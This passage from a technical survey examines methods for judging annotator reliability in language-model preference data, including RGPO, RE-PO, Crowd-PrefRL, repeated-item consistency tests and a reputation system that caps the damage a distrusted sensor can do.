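where λ controls how strongly the weight depends on agreement and is normally 1. Suppose four annotators have scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5:

| Vote | Larger share | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 100% | 0.88 |
| Three against the least reliable | 81% | 0.64 |
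| Three against the most reliable | 69% | 0.55 |
| The two most reliable against the other two | 58% | 0.51 |

Under this formula, a pair on which annotators split evenly still has more than half the weight of a unanimous one. The number of dissenters also matters more than who they are.

Finally, RGPO multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by w:

loss = −w · log σ(β·log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β·log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

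Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve 1/(1 + e^−x), π is the probability that the language model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that scales the implied reward.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They trained two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. An AI judge then compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled score, which corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. The win rates for DPO, without and with RGPO, were:

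| Dataset and model | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | 39.5 → 40.7 | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
| MultiPref, Qwen | 49.7 → 51.2 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 29.0 → 29.4 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 40.3 → 39.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |

Across all three training methods there were 36 such comparisons. RGPO scored higher in 32 and lower in 4, and all four losses were with Qwen. Two of the losses are in the table. In the other two, RGPO lowered IPO's Arena-Hard score on MultiPref from 81.3% to 80.9% and its raw AlpacaEval score on HelpSteer2 from 40.6% to 40.0%. Only 15 of the 32 gains were statistically significant, and 10 of those were for SimPO. Huang and colleagues list a single random seed, so a difference of about a point could easily be due to chance in training.

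The largest gains also came partly from very poor baselines. On HelpSteer2, Llama's Arena-Hard score was 36.9% before training, 6.1% with SimPO and 26.1% with RGPO. RGPO did much better than SimPO but still lowered the score.

### Who was reliable, or which pairs were contested?

RGPO changes two things, the labels and the weights, and Huang and colleagues removed each in turn. These are their results for DPO with Llama on MultiPref:

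| Version | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Full RGPO | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |
| Weights only | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| New labels only | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.40 |

The new labels account for most of the gain. The weights alone did about as well as plain DPO on one measure and worse on the other two. The researchers also tried using 1 − H directly as the weight, which reduces the influence of contested pairs much more. Even with the new labels, that version scored 39.06 and 35.54 on AlpacaEval, no better than plain DPO. They suggest the lower weights made the training signal too weak.

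The new labels mainly turn winners into ties. Averaging the votes equally produces ties in 12% of the MultiPref pairs, while RGPO produces them in 29%. On HelpSteer2, the share rises from 12% to 32%. Since neither version trains on ties, RGPO trains on 7,424 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO also shortens each pass through the data by about 19% and credit this to more focused training, but the smaller dataset alone explains the reduction.

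Many of these extra ties probably come from split votes. Suppose that when the true label is A, annotators vote A 75% of the time, tie 10% and B 15%, with the A and B rates swapped when the true label is B. When the true label is a tie, they vote A 35% of the time, tie 30% and B 35%. If all three true labels are equally common, a pair with the votes A, A, B and tie has a 56% chance of being a tie, whereas equal voting would have made A the winner. The calculation uses the same confusion matrix for every annotator, so the result is the same no matter who cast which vote.

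RGPO may have helped because it identified reliable people or because it dropped contested pairs. In one test that bears on this, Huang and colleagues removed the labels that annotators had marked "not confident" or "random guess" and trained DPO on the rest. This raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain, but raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by only half a point. They conclude that RGPO does more than discard doubtful data.

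However, the comparison isn't fair, because the confidence filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels (4%), while RGPO dropped 19% of the training pairs. A better test would drop as many pairs as RGPO did, but by vote count alone, or shuffle the annotators' names before running RGPO. If shuffling didn't change the results, knowing which annotators were reliable would not be helping.

HelpSteer2 happens to provide something close to that test. It doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator. All the first labels counted as one annotator's work, all the second labels as another's, and so on up to six. If many different people filled each position, a position's score doesn't measure any one person's reliability. Yet the length-controlled gain for DPO with Llama was 3.0 points on HelpSteer2 and 2.8 on MultiPref, which does identify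 its annotators. With Qwen, the gains were 2.1 and 1.1 points respectively.

Huang and colleagues reply that the positions carry information. The positions' reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. The first three had higher and less variable ratings, and the sixth had the smallest gaps between the two answers. But these differences could have little to do with the annotators. If the project asked for extra ratings only when the first few disagreed, for instance, the later positions would contain mostly contested pairs and so would look unreliable. On the present evidence, dropping contested pairs is the simpler explanation for most of RGPO's gain.

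The reliability scores are also poor for people with few labels. On MultiPref, the average score was 0.65 and most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8, but some scored below 0.4. Most of these very low scores belonged to people who had labelled only a few pairs.

This is likely because of how RGPO averages the diagonal. Suppose someone labels six pairs, of which four are truly A, one is B and one is a tie. If they get only the four As right, they are right 67% of the time, but their diagonal entries are 1, 0 and 0, so their score is 0.33, the same as a guesser's. Beta reputation avoids such jumps by starting every score at 0.5 and changing it slowly, and RGPO has no equivalent. This does little harm inside RGPO, where a newcomer's score affects only a few pairs, but it would matter a great deal if a company used the scores to decide whom to dismiss.

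### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model itself as the second opinion, so they need only one label per pair. During training, the model already implies a Bradley–Terry probability p that the chosen answer really is better. If the annotator's reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = p·η / (p·η + (1 − p)·(1 − η))

With η at 0.9, a label's w is 0.9 when the model gives both responses equal probability (p = 0.5), 0.32 when p is 0.05 and 0.08 when p is 0.01. Training applies the usual loss to the recorded label with weight w and to the reversed label with weight 1 − w. An annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels. This is essentially Chen and colleagues' formula, with a language model supplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

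In one RE-PO example, the prompt asks for the topic of a text as a single number and nothing else. The chosen answer gives the right number, then invents and solves a series of further problems. The rejected answer gives the same number with a one-line explanation. The recorded label got a w of 0.037, so RE-PO trained almost entirely on the reversed label, which seems right.

The main experiments used four training methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The datasets didn't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one "virtual" annotator. RE-PO beat the standard version of each method in all 16 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The largest gain in length-controlled score was from 28.5% to 35.5%, for DPO on Mistral. But in 3 of the 16 comparisons, RE-PO lost to label smoothing, a much simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, whoever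 gave it. For example, SimPO on Llama scored 48.1% with label smoothing and 46.9% with RE-PO.

The 7-point gain also depended on setting the initial reliability to 0.9. Values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave length-controlled scores of 30.9% to 31.4%, only about 2 to 3 points above plain DPO.

Cao and colleagues gave each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref an individual reliability score. The length-controlled score rose from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama, and gains were similar with a different AI judge. The experiment compared the method only with plain DPO, so it does not show how much the individual scores added. In the main experiments, DPO had gained 7.0 and 3.3 points without annotator identities.

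Cao and colleagues also tested the reliability estimates by taking GPT-4o's labels as the truth and adding known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset. The estimates followed the real error rates closely, and they prove that this must happen if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. Because the added noise is random, the test doesn't cover annotators who disagree with the model for a reason. They acknowledge that if the starting model is badly misaligned, RE-PO may assign high confidence to the wrong labels. The model also learns from the annotators, so agreeing with it comes to mean agreeing with most of them.

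### Crowd-PrefRL and the search for minorities

An earlier project, *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), tried to find groups of dissenters as well as unreliable individuals. In its experiments, simulated people chose between two clips of simulated robots moving. It used a spectral method from 2014 that relies on the same algebra as the example of Fay, Gus and Hal. The method records each vote as +1 or −1, measures how the votes of each pair of people vary together, and finds the set of weights that best accounts for the pattern (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). The combined label is the weighted vote.

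The simulation used 100 crowds of 7 people, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. Most of the people made errors on 15% to 40% of pairs. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than the plain majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when people's error rates varied more. In one crowd, chosen because the weighted vote's error rate was about 4 points lower, robots trained on the weighted labels also did better than robots trained on the majority labels on all three walking and running tasks.

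To test for minorities, Chhan and colleagues simulated 11 people who preferred a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 who preferred it to jump high. With clips from early in the robot's training, the majority's weights were mostly positive and the minority's negative. In a larger crowd split 110 to 40, a clustering algorithm found the two groups without prior information that they existed, and the labels it then inferred for each group were at least 99% correct. With clips from later in training, when the robot could run fast and jump high at once, the groups could no longer be distinguished because both preferred the same clips.

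These results are encouraging but come from an easy case. There were no human participants, every annotator labelled every pair, and the method assumes that a majority wants the same thing. It also can't show why a group has negative weights, so four people who had mixed up the buttons would be indistinguishable from four who preferred high jumps.

### Two camps or one unreliable group

The same ambiguity affects every method in this section. Suppose ten annotators judge a set of political answers. Six belong to one camp and four to another, the two camps want opposite things on every pair, and everyone picks their own camp's answer 90% of the time. At least three descriptions fit:

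1. The camp of six is right. Its members are 90% accurate and the other four are 10% accurate.
2. The camp of four is right, and the six are 10% accurate.
3. Neither is right. All ten report their own preferences and slip up 10% of the time.

The descriptions give exactly the same probability to every possible table of labels, so collecting more labels of the same kind can't help the developer choose between them. As with the two square roots, the methods settle the choice by assumption. An algorithm that starts from the majority vote, or treats everybody as reliable at first, will normally arrive at the first description.

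At an estimated accuracy of 10%, a minority annotator's vote for B counts as evidence for A, which is worse for the minority than being outvoted. If ten annotators split along camp lines, six for A and four for B, all ten votes count for A. Each multiplies the odds by 9, giving odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 that A is right. RE-PO would train mainly on the reverse of the four people's stated preferences. RGPO's weight for such a pair would be 0.78 if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1, compared with 0.51 if everyone's vote counted equally.

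Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and serves only to combine conflicting labels. Their method partly avoids forcing an answer, since it drops a contested pair from training if the pair becomes a tie. Otherwise, the model trains on one winner, and the people who preferred the other answer get lower reliability scores. In one MultiPref pair, about ways to keep food warm, two annotators preferred each answer and RGPO still picked a winner. MultiPref has two crowdworkers and two experts label each pair, so the vote can also split between the two groups, and a two-against-two vote doesn't show which side to believe.

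Real camps agree about many things, which gives the developer more evidence. Suppose half the pairs are factual and everyone is 90% accurate on those, while the camps stay opposed on the other half. The four in the minority now match the majority's answers about 50% of the time, so Chen and colleagues' formula would treat them as spammers and ignore even their good factual labels. The careful annotator with minority values had the same problem. But two spammers who guess would agree with each other on 50% of pairs, while two members of this camp agree on 82%. A developer who measures how often annotators agree with each other, as well as with the majority, can therefore see that the four have something in common.

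A minority of annotators who agree with one another may share values, but they may also have misread the same instruction, copied from each other, or been the only ones to notice that the neater program crashes. Gold questions can help narrow down the explanation, because people who pass them as often as everyone else are unlikely to be careless. Liu and colleagues argue that if the explanation is values, the developer first has to decide whether to estimate an average over everyone, a separate reward for each group or person, or some compromise between them. Calculating a reliability score before making that decision favours the majority by default.

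## Checking annotators against their own earlier answers

Comparing an annotator's answers with their own earlier ones helps show whether someone who disagrees with the other annotators is careless or has different values. Comparing annotators with one another can't show this. Someone who picks at random will often contradict themselves when the same pair comes up again, while someone with settled but unusual values will not.

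### The repeated-item test

Liu, Wang and colleagues turn this idea, which survey designers often use, into a formal test. The developer shows an annotator some randomly chosen pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match. As in the attention model, the annotator attends to a share η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest, where the labels match half the time. Attentive people can also change their minds, so the researchers add an instability δ and assume that a fully attentive person contradicts themselves on δ/2 of the repeats. This gives

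probability of a match = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, an annotator who pays full attention matches on 95% of repeats and one who attends to 80% of the pairs matches on 86%. The formula is the same as the one for expert checks, with 1 − δ in place of c, so the same sample-size calculation applies. With a 5% risk of error each way, telling a less careful annotator from a fully attentive one takes:

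| Attention of the less careful annotator | Match rate | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | about 110 |
| 50% | 72.5% | about 24 |
| 0% (flips a coin every time) | 50% | about 7 |

Expert checks on pairs that split 73 to 27 would need about 5,800 items to detect 80% attention.

The calculation assumes that an annotator who skims a pair the first time also skims it the second time, perhaps because it contains two long essays. If attention the second time is instead independent of attention the first time, η² replaces η in the formula, and a match rate of 86% implies 89% attention instead of 80%.

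The test compares each person's second label with their first, so it doesn't require a correct answer shared by all annotators. The formula doesn't include the share of people who prefer each answer, so the careful annotator with minority values would match their own earlier labels on 95% of repeats, the same rate as a careful annotator with majority values.

Repeats are also cheap, because they don't need an expert. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with each repeat at least 20 items after the original and preferably in a different session. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each person then gets 100 repeats, which is nearly enough to detect 80% attention. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable estimate, but by the table above, that number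 would mainly catch people who guess on more than half the pairs.

### How steady is an attentive person?

An annotator's match rate depends on the product η(1 − δ), so the developer can work out η only by assuming a value for δ. A person who pays full attention but has a δ of 0.28 matches on 86% of repeats, as does someone with 80% attention and a δ of 0.1.

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that δ should be small because attentive people mostly remember what they prefer. In their tests on two preference datasets, simulated repeats did better than the theoretical limit for expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are nearly tied. But the researchers chose the values of δ themselves and didn't measure them on people.

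There is little direct evidence about δ, but the 68% match rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that it may be much larger than 0.1. If those annotators all paid full attention, their δ was 0.64, and detecting 80% attention would take about 1,870 repeats. If their δ was 0.1, they attended to only 40% of the pairs. Neither estimate is precise, because with 75 comparisons the match rate typically varies by about 5 percentage points by chance. Still, a δ of 0.1 looks optimistic for pairs like theirs.

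δ also depends on whether a 73 to 27 split comes from people with fixed tastes or from people who each choose at random with those same odds. If tastes are fixed, attentive people match their earlier answers almost every time, and repeats work far better than expert checks. If each person chooses at random, an attentive person would match only 61% of the time, which means a δ of 0.79, and the test would need as many repeats as an expert would need checks. The repeated-item test therefore has its biggest advantage where people disagree because their tastes differ, and little or none where each person is torn.

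### Who passes and who fails

A high match rate shows that a person answers consistently, but not necessarily well. The table gives expected match rates when the developer shows the two answers in the same positions both times, and when it swaps them the second time.

| Annotator | Same positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, δ of 0.1 | 95% | 95% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks the left-hand answer | 100% | 0% |
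| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |
| Flips a coin, but recognises 90% of repeats and copies the earlier choice | 95% | 95% |
| Attentive, but often reconsiders (δ of 0.3) | 85% | 85% |

Swapping the positions of the two answers exposes annotators who always click on the left. It may also catch some who secretly paste each pair into a chatbot, since the AI judges that Jha tested often reversed their verdicts when the answers changed places.

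An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes this test because their rule is perfectly stable, but a reward model trained on their labels would learn to favour length. Ghafouri and colleagues point out a subtler version, in which one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both pass, although they are answering different questions. Gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly right would catch the length rule, and interviews could reveal the different readings of "helpful".

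Annotators who remember their earlier choices are harder to check, because they can recognize a repeated pair as a test, just as they can recognize a reused gold question. A longer gap between the two showings makes copying harder, but it also gives honest annotators more time to change their minds. Rewording the prompt would disguise the repeat, but it could also change the answer.

Bonuses increase the temptation to cheat. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose paying annotators according to their match rate, and they simulated a company that tried out 30 combinations of bonus and pass mark, with 100 repeats in each round. In the last 200 of 1,500 rounds, the company chose the best combination 90.6% of the time. But the simulated annotator could raise their match rate only by being more attentive, while a real one could cheat by keeping notes of their earlier answers.

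The annotator who reconsiders may be the most valuable of the six, yet scores slightly below one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs. With the neat program that crashes on an empty list, for example, an annotator who misses the bug both times gets a match, while one who finds it on the second reading gets a mismatch. A developer could ask people to explain the labels they changed before counting the changes against them.

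### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

Some people contradict themselves because they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on about 60 years of behavioural research to argue that this is common. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

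People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. They can choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference contains some information, because it reflects considerations the person cares about, but they may notice different ones on another occasion. A genuine preference should stay the same after a delay and a change of wording, fit with the person's related views and predict their choices.

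Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight absent preferences, collect constructed ones more carefully, and train on genuine ones, including those that conflict with other people's. They add a fourth type, the measurement artefact, where an annotator misreads the answer or misunderstands the scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.

They accept that many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one reflect stable preferences. They also consider it defensible to train on a weak preference, such as when a person would choose A over B in 75% of contexts. A repeated-item test alone can't distinguish this person from one who pays full attention to some pairs and guesses on others.

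### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompt, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. In later turns, they rated two replies at a time, both from the model they had liked best.

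In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to write candidate prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and chose mostly borderline ones. Nobody rated the same prompt twice.

Since neither project had planned a repeat test, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-repeats using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. They counted a person as inconsistent if their scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within a person's own scores.

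| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures don't fit together. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to give an overall average of 23.7. In the paper's robustness check, which uses the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) are inconsistent.

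Many pairs in this larger pool probably compare different models' replies to the same prompt. With 8,011 conversations and up to four opening replies in each, there are up to 48,066 such pairs. People should score a good reply and a bad one differently, so a high rate in this pool doesn't show that their judgments are unstable. The median of 56.4% is so close to the larger pool's rate that it probably comes from that pool, so it is weak support for the paper's claim that the typical PRISM annotator contradicted themselves on more than half of similar prompts.

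The PluriHarms rate also overstates inconsistency. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be correct there.

The three pairs that they judged equivalent give a clearer measure of consistency. Within those pairs, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. In one pair, both prompts asked how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously by changing its boron levels and overriding its safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0.

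Averages can hide this kind of instability. Two questions about taking apart an app to find its security flaws had average scores of 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so many people may have seen a real difference. One mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which could sound like ordinary plant operation to someone who doesn't know the subject. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others could disagree.

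They also ran their own survey of 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) changed their score by at least 15 points when only the wording changed.

### The 44 repeated ratings

The strictest evidence comes from PRISM. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical replies, and in 44 of those the same model had also written both. Ghafouri and colleagues read these 44 cases and sorted them into their four types:

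| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent preference | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that just repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 |

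The same person gave all three scores for the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and it is hard to think of a preference that would explain them. Scores for the neutral reply about Kanye West are easier to explain, because a reader could find it balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

The 44 cases don't show how common absent preferences are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with gaps of at least 15 points, which leaves out people who gave the same reply similar scores. The sorting also depended heavily on topic. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, decided that nobody could about greetings and thanks, and so classified all 18 of those cases as absent preferences. Much of the link between topic and type therefore follows from how they sorted the cases, though they consider it evidence for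 their categories.

Some of the repeats may have been scored in the same turn. In later turns, PRISM participants saw two replies from one model together, and the model could have produced the same text twice. A participant who expected to compare two replies might have moved the sliders apart for that reason alone. The greeting has three scores, though, so it must have come up in at least two turns. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that rating on a slider is more demanding than picking a winner and adds some noise to each person's scores. An annotator who gives two replies 60 and 75 on one day and 75 and 80 on another is inconsistent by the 15-point rule, but would pick the same winner both times.

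Even so, an easy improvement would be to stop asking people for fine-grained ratings of exchanges they have no reason to care about, such as the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving such items out of preference data or asking only whether the reply is acceptable. They also recommend an "unsure" option that annotators can use without penalty. These changes keep answers that reflect no real preference out of the data without excluding the annotator, who may have clear views about everything else.

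### Cleaning the data or changing the electorate?

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer drops inconsistent people. Since nobody in PluriHarms had rated a prompt twice, they needed a substitute for a match rate. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

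with the random sets containing as many prompts as the theme. They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

They then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and across all raters the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm rating. To imitate a small labelling project, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line.

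Their main finding is that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure appears to be the sum of two smaller ones. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). A randomly chosen half would presumably change some borderline verdicts too, but the study doesn't report how many.

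Removing the less consistent half of the raters flips some verdicts because the two halves have different standards. Suppose 30 of the 50 more consistent raters call a prompt harmful, but only 18 of the 50 less consistent ones do. That is 48 out of 100, so the majority verdict is harmless. Without the less consistent half, 60% call it harmful.

Whether this is cleaning depends on whether the ratio really measures instability, and there is a good reason to doubt that it does. Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to harmful, and people's average ratings did tend to rise with the intended level of harm. A careful rater's scores should therefore vary within a theme. Imagine two people rating five prompts about privacy, which run from an innocent question to a request for help with stalking:

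| Rater | Scores | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates mild prompts from dangerous ones | 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 | 1,325 | 1.47 |
| Finds the whole subject alarming | 80, 85, 90, 90, 95 | 32.5 | 0.04 |

The ratios assume that random sets of five ratings have an average variance of 900 for both raters. The first rater looks less consistent than chance, and the second looks extremely consistent. The second also gives much higher scores, so raters like these two would produce the negative correlation that Ghafouri and colleagues found, even if both gave the same scores when asked again. Dropping the first rater would change whose preferences are counted and remove the rater who was making finer distinctions.

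Having raters score the same items again a week later could show whether the more permissive ones have a different standard of harm or are just inconsistent. If they gave the same low scores, a developer who dropped them would be choosing the stricter standard. If their scores changed a lot, dropping them would be closer to cleaning the data.

Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity and heavier social media users gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether similar traits predicted the inconsistency ratio and found no effect large enough to be useful for screening. A filter based on the ratio would therefore be unlikely to remove one demographic group, but it could still remove a point of view, since people of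 the same age, sex and politics can disagree widely about what counts as harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model. A fair trial would compare a model trained without the least consistent raters with one trained after removing the same number of raters at random. Researchers would also have to decide whose judgements the models should predict, because a model trained only on stricter raters will do better on a test set labelled by stricter raters.

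## Limiting how much a distrusted contributor can change

A developer can use annotators' scores to exclude everyone below a cut-off, weight each person's labels, or cap the total harm one person can do. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest exclusion and weighting for consistency scores, but warn that exclusion may discard good labels along with bad ones.

Contributors can also manipulate their own scores. *Limiting the Influence of Low Quality Information in Community Sensing* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2016) proves that a fixed cut-off gives no protection against this, and presents a crowdsensing system that instead caps the harm they can do.

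### Honest only while distrusted

In the crowdsensing setting, a city runs a few accurate pollution sensors and adds readings from private ones to a live map. A factory owner could try to hide the factory's pollution by installing private sensors that report false values. Whenever a trusted sensor reports, the server scores each private reading from −1 to 1, based on how much it improved or worsened the map's prediction of the trusted measurement.

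Suppose the server uses only readings from sensors with a reputation of at least 0.5. The factory owner can report honestly whenever the reputation is below 0.5 and falsely otherwise. The server then discards every honest reading and uses every false one. Honest reports lift the reputation back to the cut-off, so the owner can repeat the cycle indefinitely and the total damage grows without limit. The proof works for any reputation formula in which steady good reports push the score towards its maximum, so switching to a better formula of this kind doesn't help.

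With the Beta formula, the sensor starts with a reputation score of 0.5. It sends a false reading and drops to 0.33, sends a true one and returns to 0.5, then repeats the cycle. After 100 rounds, the server has used 50 false readings and no true ones.

The table compares the three uses of a score over 100 rounds. An honest reading counts as +1 and a false one as −1, multiplied by the reading's weight or its chance of being used.

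| Use of the score | Net damage if the sensor always lies | Net damage if it alternates lies and honest readings |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.5, Beta reputation | 1 | 50 |
| Weight equal to Beta reputation | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Radanovic and Faltings' cap | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Weighting works far better than a cut-off against the alternating sensor, but the damage keeps growing. Under weighting, a sensor that always lies does 6.5 units of damage in 1,000 rounds. Under the cap, the total damage from either sensor stays below 0.2 units. Part of this advantage comes from distrusting newcomers, since the capped system starts by using only 9% of a sensor's readings. If it started by using half, total damage would still be limited, but to 1.39 units.

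### The Community Sensing Influence Limiter

Radanovic and Faltings call their system the Community Sensing Influence Limiter. Every private sensor starts with a small reputation ρ₀, such as 0.1, and the reputation ρ has no upper limit. Each round has four steps:

1. A sensor sends a reading, and the server calculates a new map that includes it.
2. The server publishes the new map with probability ρ/(ρ + 1). Otherwise it keeps the old map.
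3. When a trusted sensor reports, the server scores the reading by comparing the two maps, even if it discarded the new one.
4. The server multiplies the sensor's reputation by 1 + score/2.

The third step allows a distrusted sensor to earn trust, because its readings count towards its reputation even when they don't affect the map.

The random choice in the second step saves computation. An earlier influence limiter, designed for recommender systems, blended the old and new results in proportion to trust. To do that properly for a pollution map, the server would have to calculate one map for the first reading, two for the second, four for the third and so on. With 40 sensors, that is about 1.1 trillion maps per round, compared with about 40 for the random choice.

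Here is a sensor that sends three perfect readings and then three that are as bad as possible:

| Round | Reputation | Chance of use | Score | Expected effect | New reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 9.1% | +1 | +0.091 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 13.0% | +1 | +0.130 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 18.4% | +1 | +0.184 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 25.2% | −1 | −0.252 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 0.169 | 14.4% | −1 | −0.144 | 0.084 |
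| 6 | 0.084 | 7.8% | −1 | −0.078 | 0.042 |

The worst possible reading halves the reputation, while the best raises it by only half. Reputation is therefore gained slowly and lost quickly, as intended in Gompertz scoring. After six rounds the net effect is −0.07, and even if the sensor sent false readings in every later round, the net effect would only reach −0.15.

### Why the damage has a limit

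The expected effect of one reading is e = score × ρ/(ρ + 1). The update rule in the fourth step fits this quantity exactly:

new ρ + 1 = ρ(1 + score/2) + 1 = (ρ + 1)(1 + e/2)

Because ln(1 + x) is never more than x, each round changes ln(ρ + 1) by at most e/2. Adding up all the rounds, with E as the sensor's total expected effect, gives

ln(final ρ + 1) ≤ ln(ρ₀ + 1) + E/2

The server never multiplies a reputation by less than one half, so ρ stays above 0 and the left-hand side is positive. Therefore

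E > −2 ln(ρ₀ + 1) ≥ −2ρ₀

With ρ₀ at 0.1, a sensor's total expected effect can't fall below −0.2, whatever it reports and however long it takes part. A group of m malicious sensors can do at most 2mρ₀ of damage, so the limit on the total rises if one person can open many accounts.

E is a net figure. After the three good rounds in the table, the sensor has contributed 0.41 and could then do up to 0.58 of damage. A patient attacker can therefore do considerable harm at a chosen moment, but only after helping by nearly as much. The earlier help does little to offset the harm if the good readings came on ordinary days and the false ones hid a dangerous peak, unless the scoring rule gives peaks extra weight.

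The proof also covers only a sensor's direct effect on the map. Radanovic and Faltings assume that false readings don't much reduce the value of other people's honest ones. They argue that an attacker would find it hard to exploit this indirect effect without knowing when each round starts and ends, which the server can conceal.

A server that ignored all private sensors would also meet the damage limit, so Radanovic and Faltings prove a second limit, on how much useful information the server discards from an accurate sensor. It applies to sensors whose scores are positive on average, with a variance smaller than the average, and whose reporting doesn't depend on their reputation. The main part of this limit is

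(2z/h) × ln((ρ₀ + 1)/ρ₀)

where z is the sensor's highest expected score and h measures how fast its reputation grows. The number of rounds doesn't appear, because an accurate sensor's reputation grows exponentially until the server uses nearly everything it sends.

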